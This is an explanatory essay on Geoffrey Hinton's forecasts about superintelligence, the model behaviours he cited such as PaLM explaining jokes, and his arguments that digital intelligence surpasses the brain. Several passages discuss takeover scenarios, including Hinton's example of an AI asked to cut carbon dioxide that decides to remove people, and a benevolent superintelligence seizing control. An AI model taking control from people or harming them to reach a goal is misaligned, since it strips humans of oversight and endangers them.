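| April 2025, CBS | AGI or superintelligence, depending on the report | 4 to 19 years; "a good chance" of 10 or less | 2029–2044; by 2035 |
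| August 2025, Ai4 | Better than people in most domains | "Maybe five, maybe ten years" | 2030–2035 |
| Late spring 2026, Sana AI Summit | Surpasses human intelligence | Within his lifetime | Mid-2030s, on average |
| November 2026, before the Dublin summit | Smarter than people | Perhaps within 10 years | By 2036 |

Except in the Romanes Lecture, Hinton has given or implied a central date in the early to middle 2030s ever since the tweet. He said "ten years" in April 2025 and was still saying it 19 months later, so the implied date has moved slightly later. That shift probably means nothing, because ten is a round number and he was speaking off the cuff. But according to Field, he told the Toronto audience in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and his ten-year estimate does not reflect that.

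### The chance of catastrophe

Hinton's best-known probability, 10 to 20%, is his estimate of the risk that AI ends badly, not a forecast of when it will reach human level. He reached that figure in stages, offering 50% under pressure in May 2023 and settling lower by late 2024. ZME Science says he had previously put the risk of an AI apocalypse within 30 years at 10%, and had now raised it because progress was faster than he had expected and regulation was lacking. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) included the 30-year horizon in its headline that December.

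The percentage has stayed the same since then, while the event attached to it has varied:

- Extinction within 30 years, in Fortune's report of the Sana summit.
- Extinction after someone develops superintelligence, with no time limit, in another Fortune article.
- Extinction, with neither a date nor a condition, in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).
- AI taking control, in coverage of the April 2025 interview by TechSpot and others.

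For Hinton the first two are nearly the same, since someone who expects superintelligence in about ten years will think it very likely within 30. They would differ much more for a sceptic who gave superintelligence only a 20% chance of arriving by the 2050s, because a 15% risk after its arrival would then be a 3% risk overall.

Takeover and extinction differ more, as Hinton's own reasoning shows. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes a September 2026 interview with the Atlantic in which he imagined telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way was to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and would not kill them. Yet even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away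 from people, he said, "because that's the way to get stuff done". In that case humanity would lose control but nobody would die. A 10 to 20% chance of takeover should therefore imply a smaller chance of extinction, unless he thinks takeover nearly always leads to extinction.

The same month, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable ...", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had put the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Semafor doesn't give the period for Hinton's estimate, but Benčić (2026), in *Čuveni nobelovac*, reports that he meant within ten years, which makes the familiar-sounding figure considerably worse.

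His earlier figure was 10 to 20% over 30 years. If that risk were spread evenly, it would come to between 3.5% and 7% in the first ten years. A 10% risk every decade would add up to 27% over 30 years. So the remark was bleaker than his usual range, unless he thinks nearly all the danger falls in the first decade. But he was responding to someone else's estimate, and calling it "not unreasonable" is weaker than making it himself. Nothing here shows that he has replaced his own.

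### How long there is to prepare

On 16 September 2026, Hinton briefed US senators in a closed session at the Capitol. Other speakers included the physicist Max Tegmark. According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged the briefing. Ma writes that Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures.

That is a deadline for legislators. A country may need to pass a law many years before the danger it addresses, because agencies have to hire people and write rules, and because companies are harder to restrain once they have built something. Someone who expects smarter-than-human AI in ten years can say without contradiction that Congress has one year left to start.

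Five days later the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported, in the English summary of *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026), that Hinton had warned lawmakers AI "could bypass human control within a year". This confused a year to pass a law with a year until AI escapes human control. Read that way, the remark would be by far his shortest forecast, and it would contradict the ten years he was still giving in November.

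Later that month, Hinton signed a paper with a similar warning, alongside Yoshua Bengio and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They argued that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, and urged governments to act. If they are right, the final advances would come quickly, so the time to prepare could run out long before anyone can identify a machine that is smarter than people.

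### The "three years" headlines from Dublin

In the second week of November 2026, newspapers reported that Hinton said humanity had three years left. The Danish tabloid B.T. was the bluntest, with a headline that translates as "Nobel Prize-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years" (Sanganee, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, 2026). Sanganee took the story from the Telegraph, which had previewed what Hinton would tell European leaders at an informal summit in Dublin on 13 November. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) confirms that Hinton took part.

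The three-year figure came not from Hinton but from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. That week Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, where Hinton introduced him. Field reports that Christiano told the audience the risk of AI taking over in the next three years was high, and that he saw "meaningful risks" even in the next six to 12 months.

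Below the headline of Sanganee's article, Hinton says he has been telling people that AI may get smarter than them within perhaps ten years, but that he goes to Christiano's lectures and hears that it may happen in the next 18 months, "and that is frightening". The headline merges these two forecasts, which Hinton keeps separate. It also presents a high risk as a certainty and a takeover as a killing, although Christiano had warned in September that most people could die.

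Hinton bears a little of the responsibility. He chose to repeat Christiano's forecast in Dublin, and he probably wouldn't have called it frightening if he thought it was silly. Reports can fairly say that he takes a timeline of a few years seriously, which is far from predicting it.

Hinton often repeats other people's forecasts alongside his own, so the two are easy to confuse. His 2026 essay for TIME, *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, has a summary line stating that "experts believe" AI will become much smarter than humans at almost everything within 20 years. In the BBC interview he separated the forecasts more carefully, saying that quite a few reasonable experts expected superintelligence in the next few years and almost all expected it within 20, while his own estimate was about ten. He now repeats the experts' 20-year forecast for "much smarter" AI without objecting, although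 it is much shorter than the hundred years he allowed for in the Romanes Lecture.

Hinton shares his nickname with Bengio, which adds to the confusion. In May 2026 Fortune ran a headline about an "AI godfather" who warned that hyperintelligent machines could cause human extinction within ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) identifies him as Bengio in the first sentence of the article, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

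Other headlines that autumn quoted Hinton without a forecast date. Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, reported his warning in Dublin about what would happen if people cannot control AI. In October, Hinton told the Guardian that "we're creating alien beings", in answer to an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Constantin (2026) used the phrase in the title *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Hinton repeated it to Channel 4 News on 20 November, and Kennedy (2026) referred to a nuclear accident in the headline *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

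## What he had seen in the models

When interviewers asked Hinton what had changed his mind, he usually described something he had watched a language model do. A Google model had explained a joke, and GPT-4 had solved a puzzle about house paint. He had also used chatbots inside Google before the public could, worked there on an unusual kind of hardware, and stayed in touch with a former student who was chief scientist at OpenAI. Despite his inside access, most of this information was in print well before he resigned.

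### PaLM and the whale joke

In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), which aired on 9 May, Hinton called jokes his "litmus test" for whether a model could understand what was going on. He had tried the test "a year or two ago" on PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, and found that it could explain why jokes were funny. (The captions read "couldn't", but he must have said "could", because he then says he was shocked that it knew.) He told Lazarus that he came away thinking "this might just be a much better form of intelligence", and that if so it would replace people. He did not say in either interview which jokes he had used or how often PaLM got them wrong.

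Google had already published an example on its research blog on 4 April 2022. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) announced the model and showed it explaining a joke that Google's researchers had made up. In the joke, which is read out in SuperDataScience's podcast episode *PaLM* from that month, Google has hired an eloquent whale for its TPU team, and the whale has taught the team to communicate between two different pods.

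To explain it, a reader needs several facts that the joke leaves out:

- A TPU is a computer chip that Google uses for deep learning.
- Google calls a group of these chips a pod.
- A group of whales is also a pod.
- Whales call to one another, so an eloquent one might well talk to a neighbouring pod.

The reader then has to see that "pods" has both meanings here. PaLM's answer defined TPUs, gave both meanings of "pod", and then said the speaker was "pretending" the whale could communicate between two groups of chips. Recognizing the pretense is the impressive step, because the rest could be looked up in a dictionary.

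The researchers were also joking about their own work. They had trained PaLM on 6,144 chips in two pods, and getting the pods to work together was one of the achievements they were announcing. The joke was therefore unlikely to be in PaLM's training data, and The Decoder's *Google PaLM* reported that neither the joke nor its explanation was. But the researchers first gave PaLM two sample jokes with explanations and then told it to explain the third, so it didn't have to identify the text as a joke without being told.

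*Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built* (Rothman, 2023) recounts a similar experience that Hinton later had with ChatGPT. Hinton had answered an interview request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron", and asked ChatGPT to explain it. At first it said only that he was calling Fox fake news. Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", and was astonished when it added that he was comparing Fox to the addictive drug OxyContin.

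In a public conversation with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Hinton said that AI was still terrible at telling jokes, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. He expected that to change, and said that being a comedian "is not a job for the future".

### The chatbots and hardware inside Google

In Big Technology Podcast's *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), three years after he left Google, Hinton was still bringing up the chatbots that the company had been slow to release. According to the excerpt in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he said two things had made him realise how dangerous AI was, one of which was seeing chatbots, particularly Google's early ones, understand why a joke was funny. So the chatbots and the jokes are largely the same piece of evidence. Hinton also called PaLM a chatbot,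 though it was a general text predictor.

Google's best-known unreleased chatbot was LaMDA. The company demonstrated it in May 2021, at its annual developer conference, by having it speak as the dwarf planet Pluto. In January 2022 Google's researchers published a technical paper on it with sample conversations. That June a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, released a long exchange with LaMDA and said he believed it was sentient, and news media around the world covered his claim. From August, Google let some members of the public try a restricted version. By the time ChatGPT came out, people who followed the subject knew that Google had a fluent chatbot, but unlike Hinton, they couldn't question it freely.

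In his last years at Google, Hinton also studied how to run neural networks on low-power analog hardware, which computes with physical quantities such as voltages instead of exact digital numbers. The work drew his attention to how much a brain loses because it cannot copy what it has learned into another brain. He discussed analog hardware in a paper on a new training method, the forward-forward algorithm, posted online in December 2022. Google may have had private hardware designs, but the idea that affected him was public four months before he left.

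### GPT-4 and the painted rooms

At EmTech Digital on 3 May 2023, Hinton described a puzzle he had recently given GPT-4. Some rooms in his house are white, some are blue and some are yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. What should he do if he wants all the rooms to be white in two years?

GPT-4 told him to paint the blue rooms yellow. Hinton remarked that this was "not the natural solution, but it works", and it does:

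- **White rooms.** Nothing in the puzzle makes white paint change, so he can leave them alone.
- **Yellow rooms.** They will fade to white within a year, well before the deadline, so he can leave them alone too.
- **Blue rooms.** Nothing suggests that blue paint fades, so he has to do something. If he paints them yellow during the first year, the new paint has at least a year to fade, and they are white in time.

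Painting the blue rooms white would be more practical than painting them yellow, as GPT-4 suggested, because Hinton would have to live with yellow walls for months. But to reach its answer, GPT-4 had to apply the rule about fading to paint that was not yet on the wall, and fit a one-year process into a two-year deadline. Hinton said that this kind of common sense had been very hard to achieve with symbolic AI. He put GPT-4's reasoning at an IQ of about 80 or 90.

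The model could also have made the odd choice because it had read thousands of puzzles and learned to use every fact it gets, since people who write puzzles seldom include one for no reason. The detail about fading paint would have pushed it towards a solution that uses yellow. Human test-takers do this too, so this habit doesn't rule out reasoning, but it makes the answer look less inventive.

Hinton set GPT-4 the puzzle again that October, for the CBS News programme 60 Minutes, and got a different answer, which was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones. According to the answer, painting the yellow rooms white would waste resources, and the colour might be off when the yellow faded. "I didn't even think of that!" said Hinton. The advice about waste is good, but the worry about colour is doubtful, since yellow paint can fade under a coat of white without anyone seeing it. Two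 successes on one puzzle are too few to show how reliably GPT-4 could reason.

The puzzle also came too late to have started Hinton's change of mind, because he gave CBS his shorter forecast about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. At EmTech he listed GPT-4's performance among his reasons for thinking that computers might learn better than brains, so GPT-4 probably strengthened a view he already held.

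### Conversations with Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet as Hinton's student, was chief scientist of OpenAI in the spring of 2023. Hinton told Lazarus, "I talk to him regularly". He said Sutskever was "quite concerned" but did not think OpenAI would solve the problems by stopping its research.

That is an opinion about what to do, and Hinton passed on nothing about OpenAI's models. Sutskever had also been open about his views. In February 2022 he wrote on Twitter that the largest neural networks might be "slightly conscious". In March 2023, on stage with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, he argued that predicting text well takes real understanding. His example was a detective novel that ends as the detective is about to name the criminal, where a model has to have followed the plot to predict the next word.

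But Sutskever could have told Hinton about GPT-4 before its release, since OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and kept it from the public for seven months. If he did, Hinton would have known more than almost anyone outside the company when he spoke to CBS. Neither man has been reported as saying this happened, and Hinton did not give their conversations as a reason for his new forecast.

### Whether any of it was inside information

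People give more weight to a forecast if they think the forecaster has seen something they haven't. To judge whether Hinton had inside evidence of this kind, it helps to ask whether he had access that others lacked, whether the information was unavailable to the public, and whether it changed his mind.

| What he cited | Special access? | Unavailable to the public? | Changed his mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
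| PaLM explaining jokes | Yes, he could test it himself | No, Google announced the ability in April 2022 | Yes, by his own account |
| Google's chatbots | Yes | Partly; people could read about LaMDA but not use it freely | Yes, mainly because of the jokes |
| Analog hardware | Yes | Partly; he published the ideas in December 2022 | Yes |
| GPT-4 and the painted rooms | No, subscribers to ChatGPT could use GPT-4 | No | It reinforced a change already under way |
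| Talks with Sutskever | Yes | Yes, apart from the little he repeated | He has not said so |

Nothing in the table gets a clear yes to all three questions, though PaLM comes closest. Readers of a company's announcement see only the examples the company picked, while Hinton could type in his own jokes and watch for failures. That would have given him a fair idea of how reliable the model was, which outsiders could not get. But he never said how often it failed, so nobody else can use what he learned.

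When a PBS interviewer asked Hinton what he could say now that he could not have said a few months earlier, he replied, "Not much, really." Google did keep a good deal private, including PaLM's weights, employees' conversations with the chatbots, and whatever it was training next, but Hinton has not based his warning on any of it.

Google's public announcement of PaLM in 2022 contained better reasons for alarm than the model explaining a joke. Narang and Chowdhery reported that PaLM solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems, close to the 60% average for children aged 9 to 12. It beat the average person on a broad collection of language tasks, and its scores had kept rising as Google made the model larger, with no sign of levelling off. Three days later, The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it’s great at analyzing them* (2022) called the joke explanations another step towards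 human-level intelligence, and added that if PaLM learned to write jokes as well, "we might create AGI sooner than expected." The reporter had come close to Hinton's conclusion from a press announcement, a year before Hinton made it famous.

### Whether explaining a joke shows understanding

The podcast host who read out the whale joke was amazed that PaLM could understand the intention behind it, then corrected himself: "Well, not to literally 'understand' it but to be able to explain it." Hinton's critics make the same distinction.

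They have a case, because the web is full of puns and explanations of puns, and the explanations all look alike: a word has two meanings, and the joke depends on both. A model that has learned this formula only has to find the word and fill in the meanings. PaLM's developers, quoted in The Next Web, acknowledged that their test jokes "share abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay and reversed expectations.

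One way to check is to spoil the joke. If the whale taught Google to communicate between two different buildings, there would be no pun, and a model that still explained one would be reciting the formula. Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting ran a similar test in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023). They asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the results were the same 25 jokes. It could explain working jokes well, but it also made up explanations for jokes that didn't work. In *Pun Unintended* (2025), Alessandro Zangari and colleagues found that newer models had a similar weakness and were often misled by small changes to a pun. *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of research on computers and humour, concluded that the best models still fell short of people.

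These results are a problem for using jokes as a litmus test, because a model that explains why a non-joke is funny fails it. But they don't show that PaLM was reciting. Even if it explained the whale joke by formula, it had to pick out the one word that mattered and connect whales to computer chips, which probably nobody had done in print before. A person who can do that with new puns understands puns, at least most of the time. A request to explain a joke also implies that there is one, and people play along with such requests too.

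Hinton answered the critics by pointing to how the models learn. He agreed with Rothman that a chatbot is a kind of autocomplete. But to predict the next word really well, he said, "you have to understand what's being said", so training a model to predict well forces it to understand. Suppose a passage says that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and ends, "So in two years' time the yellow rooms will be". A program that only counts which words tend to occur together might well guess "yellow" instead of "white". To get passages like this right, whatever the colours and dates, a model needs something that works like knowledge of what fading is.

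The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, called this reasoning false. He wrote that a program with a large enough database could do "a half decent job" by finding the most similar sentence on file and copying what came next. He could do the same in Ancient Greek without understanding a word. He conceded that language models do more than look things up. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, applies the phrase to people. Its writer says he spends much of his time in research meetings doing glorified autocomplete. If people can make apt remarks out of habit, such remarks are weak evidence of understanding in a person or a chatbot.

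Marcus and Hinton can both be right, because half-decent prediction is much easier than really good prediction. Copying can predict common sentences but not new ones, so it can explain less of a model's success as the model improves. The argument therefore can't show whether a particular model understands anything without a test on material the model has not seen.

Marcus could point to many failures. Chatbots in 2023 said that two pounds of feathers weighed less than one pound of bricks. They could learn that Tom Cruise was Mary Pfeiffer's son and then fail to work out that she was his mother. Marcus added that Hinton had written a classic paper on teaching neural networks family relationships almost forty years earlier. LaMDA had said it enjoyed time with friends and family, though it had neither. Marcus wrote that 60 Minutes had given viewers a lesson in confirmation bias by showing them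 one puzzle that GPT-4 could solve and none that it couldn't.

He was right about the programme, and the failures were good evidence that the models of 2023 were unreliable, but they were weaker evidence about future models. A single success on an unfamiliar puzzle shows that a kind of system can sometimes solve such problems, and that may matter more for a forecast over 5 to 20 years than how often the system fails today. Models have since become much better at reasoning, and few people would now rely on questions about feathers and bricks to argue against them.

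Hinton and his critics disagree partly about what "understanding" means. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh in June 2024, Hinton complained that critics dismiss a model's answers as statistical correlations, "as if statistical correlations aren't understanding". He recalled that symbolic AI researchers in the 1970s were convinced that a program understood language if it could follow an instruction to put a particular block in a blue box. Neural networks can now do far more than that, but the critics no longer accept the test.

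He gave PBS an example of what he thinks understanding consists of. If people must choose between saying that all cats are female and all dogs male, or the reverse, most find the first more natural without reasoning it out, though both are biological nonsense. In Hinton's view, this is because the brain's pattern of activity for "cat" is more like its pattern for "woman" than its pattern for "man", and language models have learned patterns of the same sort. Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, objects to inferring a shared mechanism from shared behaviour, because many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. This is a sound objection to the claim that chatbots understand as people do, but Hinton's fear of a rival intelligence requires only that they understand in some other way, which the objection doesn't rule out.

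The writer Robert Wright, who interviewed Hinton in 1983, has since come to share much of his view. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) argues that language models learn to represent what words mean without being given definitions. He also cites tests by the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski of whether models can track what another person believes. GPT-3 got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 95%. The final version of Kosinski's study, published in 2024, used stricter tests, on which GPT-4 scored 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. That is still a large improvement in about three years, and it suggests that Hinton had noticed something real in 2022, although a joke was a rough way to measure it.

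Hinton has only grown more certain. By 2026 he was calling the idea that chatbots merely parrot text "complete nonsense", according to CEOInterviews. Marcus disagreed with him in 2023 about nearly everything the models could do, but praised him for speaking out and wrote that Hinton was "right about what's at stake."

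## The argument that digital intelligence may be better than the brain

For most of his career, Hinton thought artificial neural networks were poor imitations of the brain and expected them to get smarter as researchers made them more brainlike. By early 2023 he had abandoned this view. In a 2026 interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalled suddenly realising that digital systems had "this thing that's much better than our brains".

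Hinton gave his reasons at EmTech Digital in May 2023 and then, more carefully, in a series of lectures. The first lecture was "Two Paths to Intelligence", at Cambridge on 25 May. Its abstract, printed in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, ends with the claim that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology and may soon be much more intelligent than people. His case rests on how much a network can store, how well it learns, whether the knowledge outlives the machine and, much the strongest point, how easily copies share what they learn.

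### Storage

At EmTech Hinton said that large language models had about a trillion connections and a person about 100 trillion. Yet a model like GPT-4 knew perhaps a thousand times as much as a person, a claim that Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, also reports. Call what one person knows K:

- The person stores K in 100 trillion connections.
- The model stores 1,000 K in 1 trillion connections.
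- The model therefore has 1,000 times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, which makes 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection.

The inputs are uncertain because OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4 and there is no agreed unit for K, so "a thousand times" was a guess. If the model knows only ten times as much as a person, the ratio drops from 100,000 to 1,000. The two would be equal if the model knew a hundredth of what a person knows, so Hinton could be badly wrong about the thousand and still be right that the model stores knowledge more densely.

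The guess may even be about right for facts. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory tests that an adult retains about a billion bits. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of fact per weight. By those figures, a model with a trillion weights could store two trillion bits, or 2,000 times Landauer's estimate for an adult. Both estimates are crude, and the second comes from small models trained on invented biographies.

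Treating a weight as equivalent to a synapse is riskier. A weight is a single number, while a synapse is a living junction whose strength changes over anything from milliseconds to years and whose effect depends on timing and the chemistry around it. But this doesn't undermine Hinton's arithmetic, because if one synapse is equivalent to many weights, the brain has even more capacity than he assumed and looks even less efficient at storing facts.

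The comparison measures only general knowledge, but storing facts is a small part of what synapses do. They also handle seeing, walking, catching a ball and recognising a friend's voice. If only 1% of the brain's connections hold the sort of knowledge a chatbot is good at, each side has a trillion connections and the ratio falls to 1,000. Nobody knows the real percentage. Landauer's figure implies that the brain has 100,000 connections for every bit it retains, which suggests that it never ran short of room and had no reason to store information compactly.

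### Learning

Hinton's explanation for the tight packing was that backpropagation may be a much better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses. He had long thought that the brain uses something else. The 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation said that it was not a plausible model of learning in brains, as Rothman notes, because a brain can't go back and audit what it just did. For decades Hinton saw this as a flaw in backpropagation, but in 2023 he began to wonder whether the brain's method was the worse one.

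The obvious objection is that models need far more text than people do. The companies behind the leading closed models no longer publish how much they use, but the Chinese laboratory Moonshot did for Kimi K2, a 2025 model with about a trillion connections, as in Hinton's example. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 12 trillion words. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard under 100 million words. A billion words would be a generous estimate for a well-read adult.

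| Learner | Words met | Connections | Words per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-year-old | Under 100 million | 100 trillion | Less than one per million connections |
| Well-read adult | About 1 billion | 100 trillion | One per 100,000 connections |
| Kimi K2 | About 12 trillion | 1 trillion | 12 |

Hinton guesses that the model holds 1,000 times as much knowledge as the adult. That would be 100,000 times as much per connection but only about a twelfth as much per word, because the model was trained on 12,000 times as many words as the adult has encountered.

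These two results are consistent because a brain has far more connections than a language model but learns from far less data. A learning method that suits one of these conditions may well work badly in the other. Calling backpropagation a "better algorithm" is therefore too strong, at least without specifying the task. It seems to be better at storing a huge amount of experience in a small network, while the brain is better at learning from a little.

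Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, made this point to Rothman. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, he said, and any cat can work out how to jump across the furniture to the top of a shelf. The self-driving cars of 2023 had taken hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training.

The comparison slightly favors humans. Before learning to drive, the teenager has spent 16 years learning how objects move, with a brain shaped by a far longer period of evolution, while a network starts from random numbers. The word counts in the table also leave out everything a child sees and touches.

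In another answer, Hinton told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that people's advantage shrinks when they are compared with a model that has already been trained. Such a model often learns a new task immediately from a few examples, as PaLM did with explaining jokes. This fairly answers the claim that machines can't learn quickly, but the model's weights stay fixed while it learns this way, and it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Backpropagation produced this ability but isn't involved in using it, so the model's speed is little evidence of whether backpropagation itself learns efficiently.

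Hinton's larger conclusion doesn't depend on machines learning efficiently. They can make up for inefficiency if they can take in thousands of lifetimes of data, and his best argument is about how they do that.

### Sharing

A developer can put the same weights on many computers. Each copy reads different data and works out how it would like to change the weights, then all the copies make the average change. In symbols, for any one weight w and n copies:

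new w = old w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) ÷ n

Here Δ₁ is the proposed change from the first copy, Δ₂ is the one from the second, and so on. Each copy computes its change by backpropagation, as in the toy network at the start.

Suppose three copies of a model have a weight of 0.5. On their separate data, the error changes with the weight at rates of −4, +1 and −3. Multiplying these rates by −0.1 gives proposed changes of +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3. The average is +0.2, so the weight becomes 0.7 in every copy. Although each copy processed only its own data, this is exactly the weight a single machine would have reached by processing all three batches before taking its step, because the slope of an average error is the average of the slopes.

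At EmTech, Hinton gave the example of 10,000 copies of a digital model. He compared a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, the first doctor has about a 1% chance of having seen a case. The second has seen about a thousand cases, enough to notice which symptoms come first.

People, unlike digital models, can't copy what they learn directly to one another. Hinton said that if he learns some quantum mechanics, he can't copy his weights into someone else's brain, because that brain is wired differently, so he has to explain it in words.

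Copies of a digital model can share information much faster than people can by talking. In the interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time they average their connection strengths. English carries roughly one bit per letter, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. A 20-word sentence of about 100 letters therefore carries about 100 bits and takes eight seconds to say.

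- One exchange of weight changes: 1,000,000,000,000 bits.
- One spoken sentence: 100 bits.
- Sentences needed to match one exchange: 10 billion.
- Time to say them without a pause: 80 billion seconds, or about 2,500 years.

Not all of those bits are knowledge, though, because most of the proposed changes are tiny and many are redundant. In 2017 Yujun Lin, Song Han and colleagues found, in much smaller networks, that 99.9% of the exchange was unnecessary for good training. If the same held for a trillion connections, the useful part would be a billion bits, which is still ten million sentences, or two and a half years of talking. A sentence can also convey more than its bits suggest, because the listener already knows so much. Someone who hears "the bridge is out" may replan a whole journey. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, from June 2025,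 Hinton gave a lower figure than this arithmetic does, calling digital copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". He is probably right, even after a generous allowance for redundancy.

Brown quotes Hinton as saying that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", but averaging doesn't quite do that. If only one copy among 10,000 encounters a fact, averaging divides its update by 10,000, and the fact may barely register until other copies encounter it too. (Developers can compensate with bigger steps, up to a point.) When the copies read similar data, their updates mostly agree, and averaging mainly removes noise. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so 10,000 copies give an estimate with one-hundredth of the noise. The copies do learn from a broader range of data than one copy could, but they don't learn 10,000 times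 as fast.

The copies that chat with the public don't normally pool information from their conversations either, because their weights stay fixed between rounds of training. The sharing happens while the developer trains the model, and it has been routine for years. Google trained PaLM this way on two pods of chips. Each pod held a copy of the weights, processed half of every batch and sent its proposed changes to the other pod.

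So sharing is already part of the reason the machines know so much, and by that autumn Hinton was saying so himself. In an abstract for a talk at MIT, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he gave it as the reason chatbots "can learn thousands of times more than any one person".

That explanation weakens his earlier one. If a model knows a great deal because thousands of copies did the reading, then its knowledge is poor evidence that backpropagation beats the brain's algorithm. This leaves unexplained only how compactly the model stores that knowledge, and the brain may have had no need for compact storage. In the Bristol abstract, Hinton named sharing and immortality as advantages of digital minds but did not list a better algorithm. He also wrote that language models understand language in much the same way as people do, which means their advantage comes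 from being digital rather than from how they think.

### Mortal computation and the Forward-Forward algorithm

Hinton came to think that digital intelligence may be better than the brain while working on low-power analog hardware, an alternative to digital computing. When an interviewer asked why he had changed his mind, he answered, "It was because of the research I was doing at Google", according to an online collection of his remarks.

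An ordinary computer keeps software separate from hardware, so any suitable machine can run the same program and get the same result. To guarantee this, engineers have to make billions of transistors act as exact switches, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of electricity. An analog network doesn't need that exactness. Its weights are the conductances of its components, which measure how easily they let current pass. A voltage across a component produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up where wires join. The circuit therefore multiplies inputs by weights and sums them, which is most of what a neural network does, using very little energy. The chip learns by changing the conductances.

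Hinton told Rothman that such a machine might need thirty watts where a digital one needs a megawatt, about 33,000 times as much. But no two chips are exactly alike. Each would learn to use its own quirks, so its conductances would be useless on any other chip. Its knowledge would be lost when it died, which is why he called the approach mortal computation. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes it as computing in which software and hardware are no longer clearly separate.

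A mortal computer could pass on what it had learned through distillation, a method Hinton had helped to develop for digital networks. A younger machine would train until its answers matched an older one's. Hinton told Rothman that analog machines "would have to go to school", and that distillation works best when the teacher gives more than the right answer. For example, an art teacher who says that a painting is a Titian, but oddly like a Raphael, teaches the class more than one who only says "Titian". Even so, Hinton called education "a slow and painful process" in the Cambridge abstract.

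They would also need a new way to learn. Backpropagation requires "perfect knowledge of the forward pass", according to *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023). In the toy network, the computer could work out the effect of the first weight only because it had the exact value of the second, which was 2. Nobody knows such values exactly on an analog chip full of quirks. The brain presumably has the same problem. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), Hinton was motivated by the lack of convincing evidence that the cortex sends error signals backwards or stores its activity for a later backward pass.

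His proposal, posted in December 2022, was the Forward-Forward algorithm. It replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward ones, and gives each layer a goal of its own, which Hinton called "goodness". One version of goodness is the sum of the squares of the units' values, so a layer with units at 1, 2 and 0 has a goodness of 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. To teach a network to read handwritten digits:

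1. Show it a picture of a 7 together with the correct label, "7". In every layer, adjust the weights to raise that layer's goodness.
2. Show it a picture with a wrong label, say a 7 marked "4". In every layer, adjust the weights to lower the goodness.
3. To read a new digit after training, try it with each of the ten labels and pick the label that gives the highest goodness.

In the forward-forward algorithm, nothing travels backwards through the network, and each layer needs only its own inputs and outputs. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) stresses that backpropagation serves one goal for the whole network, while the forward-forward method gives each layer its own local goal.

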